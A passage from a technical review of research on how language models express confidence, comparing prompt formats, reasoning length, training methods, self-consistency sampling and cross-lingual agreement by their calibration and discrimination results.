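| Number | Reason step by step. Then give the letter of your answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is correct. | B, 80 | 0.80 |
| Verbal category | Reason step by step. Then give your answer and one of these labels: very unlikely (0–0.2), unlikely (0.2–0.4), about even (0.4–0.6), likely (0.6–0.8), very likely (0.8–1.0). | B, likely | 0.70, the middle of the range |
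| Distribution | Reason step by step. Then give the probability that each option is correct. The four numbers must add up to 100. | A 10, B 75, C 10, D 5 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | Proposed answer: (B) carbon dioxide. Is the proposed answer correct? Reply "true" or "false". | "true" has probability 0.72, "false" 0.18 | 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80 |

In the last row, the model gives the remaining 0.10 to other words, so the score divides by the total for "true" and "false".

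The distribution is meant to stop a model from contradicting itself. According to earlier work described in *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025), a model may give answer A with 100% confidence and then give answer B with 95% when asked again. A distribution can't prevent this across two replies, but within one reply it makes the model weigh the options against each other and shows which option came second. If the numbers don't add up to 100, one can divide each by their total.

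The closest method that researchers have tested on reasoning models is the *Top-K* prompt, which asks for the K best guesses and a probability for each. With K = 4, it would cover every option of a four-option question, though it doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 100%.

P(True) probably has the same problem after reasoning as the answer-token probability, since a trace that supports B makes "true" the natural continuation. If the trace is removed, the model has to judge the answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. Letting the model reason again before it replies might not help, because the new trace would also end in a verdict and push the probability of "true" close to 0 or 1. The studies of long reasoning discussed below used stated confidence rather than P(True), so they don't settle how serious this problem is. P(True) also requires a choice of language for the checking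 prompt, in addition to the languages of the question and answer, and Yeom and colleagues varied the checking prompt's language.

### How the scale, the wording and the timing matter

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to choose among ten categories, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). They also tried the phrases without the ranges, and a bare probability. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its larger R1:

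| Scale | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten phrases with ranges | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Ten phrases alone | 0.059 | 0.762 |
| Bare probability | 0.184 | 0.806 |

The bare probability gave much worse calibration but slightly better discrimination. The same was true of two other reasoning models, GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep. A finer scale may let a model separate answers that would otherwise share a category, even if all the numbers are too high.

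Confidence phrases are riskier than numbers in a multilingual system, since a translated "highly likely" might suggest a different probability. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked only for numbers because cultures interpret expressions of confidence differently. Giving each phrase a probability range may be a reasonable compromise, but Yoon and colleagues tested this only on English questions.

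Mei and colleagues compared a basic prompt with three others, which asked for step-by-step analysis, a confidence estimate at every step, or the five best guesses. On average, the prompt's wording made little difference to accuracy or calibration. Asking for five guesses lowered the calibration error of o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet less accurate and less well calibrated.

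Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that asking a model for its confidence before it reasons and asking after it reasons produce estimates of different things. In the earlier example, 60% of the model's traces lead to B and 40% to C. If B is correct, the ideal confidence before reasoning is 0.6, the model's chance of answering correctly. After reasoning, the ideal confidence is close to 1 if the model chose B and close to 0 if it chose C.

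Finlay and colleagues trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters in several ways. Two of these taught the model to state the share of its attempts at a question that were correct, and differed mainly in whether it did so before reasoning or after answering. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, asking beforehand gave AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57 for the two sizes, compared with 0.62 and 0.73 when asking afterwards. Confidence stated in advance might still help decide whether to attempt a question, but it's a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

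### Evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts from the same families. They used two sets of factual questions and four sets of multiple-choice questions (the maths and non-maths parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro). By their count, the reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration and discrimination in 33 of 36 comparisons.

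This count slightly overstates how often the reasoning models did better. The detailed results contain a fourth exception, in which R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than its counterpart on MMLU-Pro maths. The figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are also identical to three decimal places on all six sets, which suggests a copying error. Even without one of these two models, the reasoning models would have done better in most of the comparisons.

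Separate tests of Qwen3 avoid the suspect figures and allow a cleaner comparison, because the model's reasoning can be switched on and off. When the confidence scale used only phrases, reasoning raised accuracy on TriviaQA only from 71.7% to 74.2%, but it lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

Multiple-choice questions show a more mixed picture. In each cell below, the first value is for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, and the second is for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

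| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA, maths | 48.5% → 59.2% | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | 33.3% → 40.1% | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
| MMLU-Pro, maths | 66.9% → 78.5% | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 56.0% → 64.6% | 0.230 → 0.039 | 0.636 → 0.654 |

An overconfident model becomes better calibrated just by getting more answers right. On the non-maths part of SuperGPQA, accuracy rose by 6.8 points while ECE fell by 18.6, so higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in calibration. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, and average confidence would have fallen from about 76% to 65%.

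Discrimination improved much less. In the non-maths subjects of SuperGPQA, it was close to chance with or without reasoning.

The answer options can also influence a model's reported confidence. Yoon and colleagues found that non-reasoning models tended to report 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and to choose the closest option and report 85% when it wasn't. Yoon and colleagues call the resulting AUROC inflated, and attribute to this the cases where the non-reasoning model ranked its answers better. But a missing answer is real evidence of a mistake, so a multiple-choice system could use it. The same model wouldn't have this evidence if it had to answer without options.

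### What in the trace helps

To find out which parts of the reasoning matter, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked for the answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 made the two harder kinds of edit, removing words of doubt such as "maybe", or cutting everything that didn't directly support the final answer. The results on TriviaQA were:

| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
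| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without reflection on its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without words of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives nearly quadrupled the ECE without reducing accuracy. Removing the words of doubt also made the model overconfident, but its confidence scores ranked answers better than before. Nearly all of these scores were either 95%, mostly for right answers, or 65%, mostly for wrong ones.

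These edits show that the model's stated confidence depends on what the reasoning trace contains. They are weaker evidence that exploring alternatives gives the model new information about how likely it is to be right, since anyone who read only the arguments for one answer would be more confident in it.

Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. GLM-4-32B's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. The benefit therefore doesn't require special training in reasoning.

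Podolak and Verma varied the length of the reasoning trace by stopping it at a fixed number of tokens or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions, after removing the options from those that had any. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning, 0.72 with about 220 tokens, and 0.85 with 3,400 tokens. On factual questions, 220 tokens raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

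Reasoning made the model's confidence scores useful for ranking answers, but they were still too high to use as probabilities. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy reached 63%, while confidence averaged about 89%, 26 points above accuracy. Average confidence was about 95% for correct answers and 80% for incorrect ones.

### Where the number comes from

Podolak and Verma wanted to know whether a model gets its confidence from an internal estimate or infers it from the alternatives in its trace. They gave DeepSeek's traces to GPT-4o-mini, asked it to predict DeepSeek's final answer, and used the spread of its predictions as an uncertainty estimate. This estimate was high when a trace made several answers seem possible.

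With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's estimate had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting DeepSeek's mistakes, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no direct access to its uncertainty, and that its stated confidence mostly summarizes the doubts and alternatives in the trace.

The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the text of the trace contains enough information to rank the answers about equally well. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's number comes from that text. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions without the trace, in which case its uncertainty would partly reflect its own knowledge.

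The poor scores without reasoning show that the model's stated confidence doesn't express an internal estimate of how likely it is to be right, but the model may still have one. Kyriakou and colleagues' classifier, which used Qwen3 8B's internal states, suggests that models can contain information about their own correctness that takes other tools to extract.

If the trace does supply most of the information, a second model could estimate confidence for any system that shows its reasoning. The language of the trace might then matter a lot. A model that considers fewer alternatives when it writes in Swahili would give itself and any reader less information for estimating confidence, even if it knew the subject equally well. Podolak and Verma didn't test this.

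### Evidence that more reasoning increases overconfidence

Mei and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five mostly English benchmarks, four of which had fixed answer options. The models often reported more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. They seemed well calibrated on easy benchmarks, where high confidence is usually justified, and poorly calibrated on hard ones. All four models date from December 2024 to February 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

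They then ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini with low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort improved accuracy and calibration when averaged over all the questions. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions without options, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

The clearest sign of harm was on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Since none of the answers were correct, the ECE on these questions is just the model's average confidence. Going from low to high effort raised it by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

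Discrimination may still have improved if confidence rose more in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Mei and colleagues report no AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether it did.

They also tested whether a model could correct its confidence by criticizing its own reasoning. In a new session, the model received the question, the earlier trace and the answer, and had to estimate how likely the answer was to be right, but couldn't change it. This is close to P(True), except that the model writes a number. One version of the prompt was neutral, one included an instruction to identify flaws, and one included that instruction but left out the earlier confidence.

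On average, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse and the two critical prompts improved it, especially on SimpleQA. In one example, o3-mini gave a wrong date for an artwork with 75% confidence, then lowered its confidence to 20% after listing the flaws in its reasoning. DeepSeek R1 also improved, but Claude became more overconfident.

A chemistry question from GPQA shows the difference. The correct option was D, but o3-mini chose C with 95% confidence. Its confidence stayed at 95% after the neutral prompt and fell to 75% and 80% after the critical ones. Claude chose A with 90% confidence. After each of the three prompts, it accepted the same mistaken chemistry and gave 95%.

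Prompting a model to look for flaws might also lower its confidence in correct answers. If the model is overconfident on hard questions, this would reduce the ECE even if it found no real mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, the critical prompt slightly increased the ECE on StrategyQA, an easier dataset, when it left out the earlier confidence. Self-criticism is only worth using if it lowers confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, which can't be determined from the average ECE.

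### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are better calibrated than similar models that don't reason, while Mei and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are well calibrated. Both groups can be right, since R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE of 0.245 on the non-maths part of SuperGPQA is bad, but better than its non-reasoning counterpart's 0.431.

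The studies also started from different amounts of reasoning. Podolak and Verma's largest gains came from the first few hundred tokens, while Mei and colleagues' lowest setting already included some reasoning. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to completed traces and found that this didn't reliably improve calibration. A plausible explanation for all three results is that considering some alternatives helps a great deal, and further reasoning helps only when it leads to new ones. A longer trace that keeps returning to the same wrong answer could easily raise the model's confidence in it.

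Podolak and Verma found that confidence in wrong answers fell with more reasoning, while Mei and colleagues found that it rose. But accuracy improved with more reasoning in the first study, so the remaining wrong answers may have been on the questions that were hardest for the model and on which it was least confident. Mei and colleagues tracked the same questions across levels of reasoning effort, so their study is better evidence of how confidence changes when reasoning fails to correct a mistake.

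The confidence scale probably contributes too. Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, while Yoon and colleagues mostly used ten categories. For R1-Distill-Qwen on TriviaQA, replacing the categories with a bare probability raised the ECE by 0.142, more than the difference between many of the models. Model choice also matters, since Claude and o3-mini responded differently to both extra effort and self-criticism. Yoon and colleagues also found that the benefit of reasoning grew with model size, so results at 32 billion parameters may overstate what a 7-billion-parameter model would gain.

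The safest conclusion for multiple-choice systems is that a moderate amount of reasoning usually makes stated confidence less exaggerated. The evidence that it helps to rank answers by how likely they are to be right is strong for factual questions without answer options and weak for hard multiple-choice questions outside maths.

### What training changes

Training after pre-training can change a model's confidence in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which learning from human feedback changed models' stated confidence while their performance on the task improved.

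*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about maths. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct traces from a stronger teacher. In reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own traces and the teacher guided it token by token. The paper measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were, and didn't ask the model to state its confidence.

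Before any reasoning, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.594 for predicting which questions the original model would solve. Distillation raised it to 0.644, fine-tuning lowered it to 0.526, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.320. A value that far below 0.5 means confidence tended to be higher on the questions the model went on to fail. However, the measure uses only the first token of the response, so it may partly reflect how each version tends to begin.

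The order reversed once the traces were complete. Li, Du and colleagues kept the 10% of traces with the highest confidence for each question and took their most common answer. Compared with a vote over all the traces, this raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the reinforcement-learning version, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the fine-tuned version and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled version. In the distilled version, wrong traces ended with higher confidence than correct ones. A score that works on one reasoning model may therefore fail on another, even if both started from the same model and learned from the same questions.

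Finlay and colleagues trained stated confidence directly, using maths questions with numerical answers and models that already wrote a confidence with each answer. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, the confidence became useless. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 38.6% and an ECE of 0.609. These add up to almost exactly 1, so the model must have reported about 100% confidence for nearly every answer. The larger model did the same.

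The remedy is to reward the number as well. A method called RLCR adds a term based on the Brier score, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is the outcome, 1 or 0:

$$R = c + 1 - (p - c)^2$$

Suppose the model answers some kind of question correctly 60% of the time. Always stating a confidence of 1 gives an average penalty of 0.40 in the squared term. Always stating 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the lowest possible average. The separate reward for correct answers is necessary because otherwise the model could score well by giving wrong answers with a confidence of zero.

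CALIBER asks for confidence both before and after reasoning. It trains the early number to match the share of the model's attempts at the question that were correct, and the later one to match whether the particular answer was correct. The results for the later number on GPQA were:

| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.419 | 0.584 | 0.248 | 0.626 |
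| Reward for correct answers only | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.400 | 0.503 |
| RLCR | 0.149 | 0.601 | 0.130 | 0.618 |
| CALIBER | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.025 | 0.731 |

Training only on maths with either method greatly reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice science questions. RLCR also reduced the larger model's accuracy to 43%, while CALIBER kept it at 58%, close to the 60% reached by rewarding only correctness.

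The two-part design seems to help calibration more than discrimination. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143, but its AUROC hardly changed. A version that gave only one number, after answering, also had an AUROC of 0.733.

For the smaller model, even CALIBER's good ECE on GPQA is misleading. The model's accuracy was 38.2% and its Brier score was 0.246. Reporting a confidence of 0.382 for every answer would have given a slightly better Brier score of 0.236. Training had lowered the model's confidence on hard science questions, but its confidence still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough.

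## Does agreement among several answers show that the answer is right?

Another way to estimate confidence is to run the model several times on the same question and see how much its answers vary. *Self-consistency* is the share of these sampled answers that match the most common one. Suppose a model answers the question about plants ten times, choosing B seven times, C twice and A once. The system then answers B with a confidence of 0.70.

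*Answer entropy* also takes account of how the other answers divide. If $p_a$ is the share of samples that chose option $a$, then

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. With four options, the maximum is ln 4, about 1.39, which occurs when every option gets the same share. This split has 58% of that maximum.

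The two measures can rank questions differently. A split of six to four between two options has a self-consistency of 0.60, which suggests more doubt than in the example, but an entropy of 0.67, which suggests less.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true probability of answering B is 0.70, the observed share of B answers will be off by at least 0.1 nearly three-quarters of the time. With very few samples, self-consistency also tends to be too high, since one sample always gives a score of 1 and two can give only 0.5 or 1.

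Agreement also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organization Kreeda Bharti was established. The right answer is 1992. At the default temperature, the answers averaged about 1992 but varied by about eight years. At a temperature of zero, the model gave the same wrong answer, 1986, every time.

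### What extra samples add

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compares self-consistency with stated confidence in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's traces. The 17 tasks are in English and mostly multiple-choice. Each model answered every question ten times, and the study then repeatedly drew two, five or eight of those answers. It averaged stated confidence over the samples that chose the majority answer. A combined score is the average of this number and self-consistency. The AUROCs were:

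| Score | Samples | Maths | Other STEM subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with the combined score did better than eight samples with either score alone. Comparing two answers can reveal uncertainty that the stated confidences miss. Suppose two runs choose B with stated confidences of 80% and 90%. Their average is 0.85 and their self-consistency is 1, so the combined score is 0.925. If the second run had chosen C with 90%, self-consistency would be 0.5 and the system would break the tie at random, with a combined score of 0.65 for B or 0.70 for C. As the number of samples grew, the two scores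 ranked the questions more similarly, which would explain why combining them then helped less.

Self-consistency did worse than stated confidence on average, but not in every subject. With eight samples, its AUROC was higher in law (0.668 against 0.594) and on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, and slightly higher in physics and engineering.

The study allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. Going from two samples to eight takes about four times as much compute, and outside maths it raised the combined AUROC by only about 0.02. A second sample seems worthwhile if errors have serious consequences, but a third or fourth is harder to justify. The study measured only how well the combined score separates right answers from wrong ones, so the score would need a separate calibration check before anyone read it as a probability.

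Long reasoning also made agreement less informative. In maths, physics and psychology, for the same total number of tokens, self-consistency had a lower AUROC when gpt-oss-20b used high reasoning effort than when it used low effort. Perhaps the model already rules out the alternatives within each long trace, so separate traces more often end in the same answer, right or wrong.

### How often unanimous answers are wrong

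Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, measured the entropy of five answers, which they call *answer instability*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 school maths problems, 50 MMLU questions and 30 tasks with formatting rules, without prompting the models to reason step by step. The majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time when the five answers differed and 9.5% of the time when all five agreed.

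Agreement was less useful for multiple choice than those figures suggest. The AUROC was 0.963 on the formatting tasks but only 0.656 on the MMLU questions. Of the models' 101 errors, 40 were unanimous. The reported accuracies imply that 30 of the 101 errors were on formatting tasks, and an AUROC of 0.963 means that at most two of those 30 were unanimous. So at least 38 of the 71 errors on maths and multiple-choice questions were unanimous, and a check for disagreement would have missed more than half of the 71.

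The same level of agreement can also correspond to different accuracy on different tasks. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. The majority answer was right only about 67% of the time when agreement was high, about 43% when it was medium, and about 32% when it was low. Giving more weight to answers the model was more certain of raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points when the answers conflicted, but hardly at all when agreement was high.

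### Asking the same question in several languages

Repeated answers in one language can repeat the same misunderstanding of its wording. Translating the question might expose such mistakes. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Translate the question and its options into several languages.
2. Have the model answer each version, preferably more than once.
3. Match each answer to the original option. If the options stay in the same order, B in Swahili is B in English.
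4. Average the support for each option over the languages.

If $\hat p_l(y)$ is the share of answers in language $l$ that chose option $y$, and the weights $w_l$ add up to 1, the confidence in $y$ is

$$c(y) = \sum_l w_l\,\hat p_l(y)$$

Suppose option B gets 90% of the answers in English, 80% in Spanish and 40% in Swahili. Weighting the three languages equally gives B a score of 0.70, while weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give it 0.76. Giving less weight to a language in which the model hardly does better than guessing makes sense, but choosing the weights well requires questions with known answers. A low weight for Swahili could also suppress a correct answer that the model can produce only in that language.

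Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) used the equal-weight version to train Qwen2.5 models on maths in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*. They rewarded answers that were common across languages, without checking whether they were correct. Average accuracy on translated school maths problems rose by 7.8 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 21.7 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. The shared answer must therefore have been right often enough to learn from. But the training also rewards agreement on wrong answers, so the level of agreement might be a less reliable guide to whether an answer is right in a model trained this way.

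*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) uses agreement between languages to decide whether to answer a multiple-choice question. It translates the question into six languages, has the model answer each version, and translates the answers back. It then picks the answer whose text is most similar to the others. The confidence score is that answer's average similarity in meaning to the other answers, with similarities above 0.8 multiplied by 1.5. Six identical answers would therefore score 1.5, so the score isn't a probability. The system abstains if the score is below a cutoff.

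Duwal tested Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and three sizes of Gemma 2 on 200 MMMLU questions in each of six languages. There were three sets of languages to translate into: high-resource ones such as German and Spanish, mid-resource ones such as Greek and Hindi, and low-resource ones such as Nepali and Zulu. The best results for each question language were:

| Question language | Best score without MKA | Best score with MKA | Relative change |
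|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.245 | 0.420 | +71.2% |
| English | 0.620 | 0.716 | +15.5% |
| Indonesian | 0.435 | 0.528 | +21.4% |
| Swahili | 0.285 | 0.342 | +20.1% |
| Japanese | 0.515 | 0.455 | −11.6% |
| Yoruba | 0.390 | 0.294 | −24.6% |

The gain in Bengali is less impressive than it looks because the scores with and without MKA are calculated differently. The score without MKA is accuracy. The score with MKA is the share of questions that the system either answered correctly or was right to decline, multiplied by the share that it answered. This second score can be higher than accuracy even if the system declines questions at random. Gemma 2 27B, which had the best Bengali result with MKA, had an accuracy of 0.155 without it. Declining a random 39% of the questions would have raised its score to about 0.26. MKA reached 0.42, so agreement probably contributed too. But 0.155 is well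 below the 0.25 expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often gave unusable answers or that the automatic scoring missed correct ones. Some of the gain may come from avoiding those problems.

Duwal suggests that poor translation explains the result in Yoruba. The pipeline compares translated answer texts, so translation in either direction can introduce errors. Matching option letters instead would make the second translation unnecessary.

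An earlier method, described in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), uses feedback in several languages instead of additional answers. A model answers a question and then generates three paragraphs of feedback on its answer, each in a language related to that of the question. The model then uses the feedback to classify the answer as true or false, and the system abstains if the model classifies it as false. The method produces a decision to answer or abstain, but no graded score.

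They tested the method on Aya-13B, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now old models, using machine-translated questions. Their measure, *abstain accuracy*, is the share of questions on which the system was right to answer or right to abstain. These are GPT-4's results on a multilingual version of MMLU:

| Method | 8 high-resource languages | 7 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency with a threshold | 0.735 | 0.591 |
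| Feedback in the question's language | 0.728 | 0.613 |
| Feedback in English | 0.789 | 0.617 |
| Feedback in three random languages | 0.698 | 0.631 |
| Feedback in three related languages | 0.785 | 0.678 |

Feedback in related languages scored 5.7 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages than the best earlier method, which scored 0.621. This is a relative improvement of 9.2%. It had no advantage over English feedback in the high-resource languages. Self-consistency dropped from 0.735 to 0.591, but this alone doesn't show that agreement ranks answers less well in low-resource languages. A model that knows less in those languages would also score lower, because a system that never abstains has an abstain accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy.

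The feedback seems to have been useful partly because the paragraphs disagreed. GPT-4 itself classified the three paragraphs as conflicting in 59.6% of cases when the languages were related, and in less than 48% with each of the other choices of language. With related languages, the final decisions were most accurate when the paragraphs conflicted. When Aya-13B wrote the feedback on GPT-4's answers, abstain accuracy rose from 0.678 to 0.715 in low-resource languages but fell from 0.785 to 0.760 in high-resource languages.

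### Whether different languages make different mistakes

Agreement between languages is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a question has two options and a model answers its English, Spanish and Swahili versions, each correctly 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The chance that a unanimous answer is right is therefore

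$$\frac{0.343}{0.343 + 0.027} \approx 0.93$$

If the three versions always give the same answer, unanimity adds nothing and the chance is still 0.70. An intermediate case is a model that gives one shared answer to all three versions 30% of the time and otherwise answers them independently, which makes the correlation between errors 0.3:

| Correlation between errors | How often all three agree | How often a unanimous answer is right |
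|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

More answer options would make agreement stronger evidence if the wrong answers were spread evenly. With four options and independent errors, three wrong answers would rarely match, and a unanimous answer would be right about 99% of the time. But real questions often have one tempting wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Using different models therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also reports that language models' errors often fall on the same cases, based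 on votes from 28 models on four tasks.

A standard formula expresses this as the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated votes are worth, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent votes. As the number of attempts grows, the number of independent votes they are worth approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand attempts are worth only about ten independent votes, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra votes make the wrong result more certain.

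Translation would help if it made the errors less correlated, but the best available evidence suggests that it often doesn't. Piratla and colleagues compared ordinary MMLU questions with versions that mixed languages between the question and its options, taking ten samples per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek R1. They estimate that the most common answer was the same in both versions for about 95% of the questions. Mixing languages mainly made the answers more scattered. The most common answers matched more often when the model was more consistent in the original language.

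Voting within one language can recover much of the accuracy lost in the change of language, but a second language is less useful as an independent check. If a model were right on 90% of the original questions and agreed with itself on 95%, at least half of its original errors would reappear in the other version. The study covers only five languages on MMLU, and its claims don't extend to languages that are poorly represented in training data. In those languages, the answers might differ more, but they would also be less accurate.

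Wrong answers can agree for several reasons. The same model answers every version, so a misconception from its training data can affect every language. A model that prefers option A when it is unsure will also seem consistent if the options are always in the same order. Shuffling the options for each version, and tracking where each one went, would remove this false agreement. Changing the instructions may not be enough to prevent shared errors, since *Model Capability Dominates* found that assigning different reasoning strategies to different attempts didn't help in competition maths.

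Translation can make answers agree when they are wrong or disagree when they are right. If one system translates an ambiguous English question into six languages, it may choose the same wrong meaning each time. A mistake in only one language can make correct answers differ. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found such a mistake in a maths problem that a human had translated into German. In English, every second glass costs 60% of the $5 price, but in German every glass after the first does, so four glasses cost $16 in English and $14 in German. A model that solved both versions correctly would give two different answers and seem unsure.

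### When the right answer depends on the language

Different answers to the same question can all be correct. Suppose the question is "Which number do you call for an ambulance?" and the options are 112, 119, 911 and 999. A model might reasonably choose 119 in Japanese and 911 in English, because the question doesn't name a country and the language is the only clue to which one is meant.

Language can also affect an answer's content in less obvious ways. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), researchers translated models' responses into English and had another model guess their cultural context. For most responses, that model still picked the culture associated with the original language.

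Medicine has some real differences of this kind. Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024), in *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer*, note that clinical guidelines vary between countries, for example on lower back pain. People may also disagree about whether language should matter. A survey in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked participants whether medical answers should depend only on scientific knowledge or follow the medical practices of the language's culture.

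The practical solution is to state the country or other context in every version of the question. Any remaining disagreement is then more likely to reflect a mistake. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) reports that Claude gave consistent answers in Mongolian and English to only 65.2% of questions about Mongolian culture, and every open model tested was below 50%. Since the questions were about the same culture in both languages, most of these differences probably reflect gaps in knowledge.

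Agreement can also hide a cultural mistake. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes a model that has information that its user is from Mexico but gives the answer associated with the United States in every language. The model would have perfect self-consistency, and translating the question would not reveal the mistake.

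## How much does the reliability of confidence differ among languages?

GPT-3.5 sounded almost equally certain in languages it handled well and in languages it handled poorly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) asked it the same 1,000 trivia questions in six languages, and native speakers judged whether each answer was right and whether it sounded certain. In English, 99% of the answers sounded certain and 83% were right, while in Hindi all of them sounded certain and about 13% were right. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but newer models still have this problem.

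Zhou and colleagues compared eight model families of 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMMLU, using 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages. The prompts contained eight solved examples in the language of the question, and the models answered without reasoning first. The confidence score was the answer-token probability. The results for "other languages" are averages over the 14 languages besides English:

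| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.804 | 0.641 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.662 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.823 | 0.734 |
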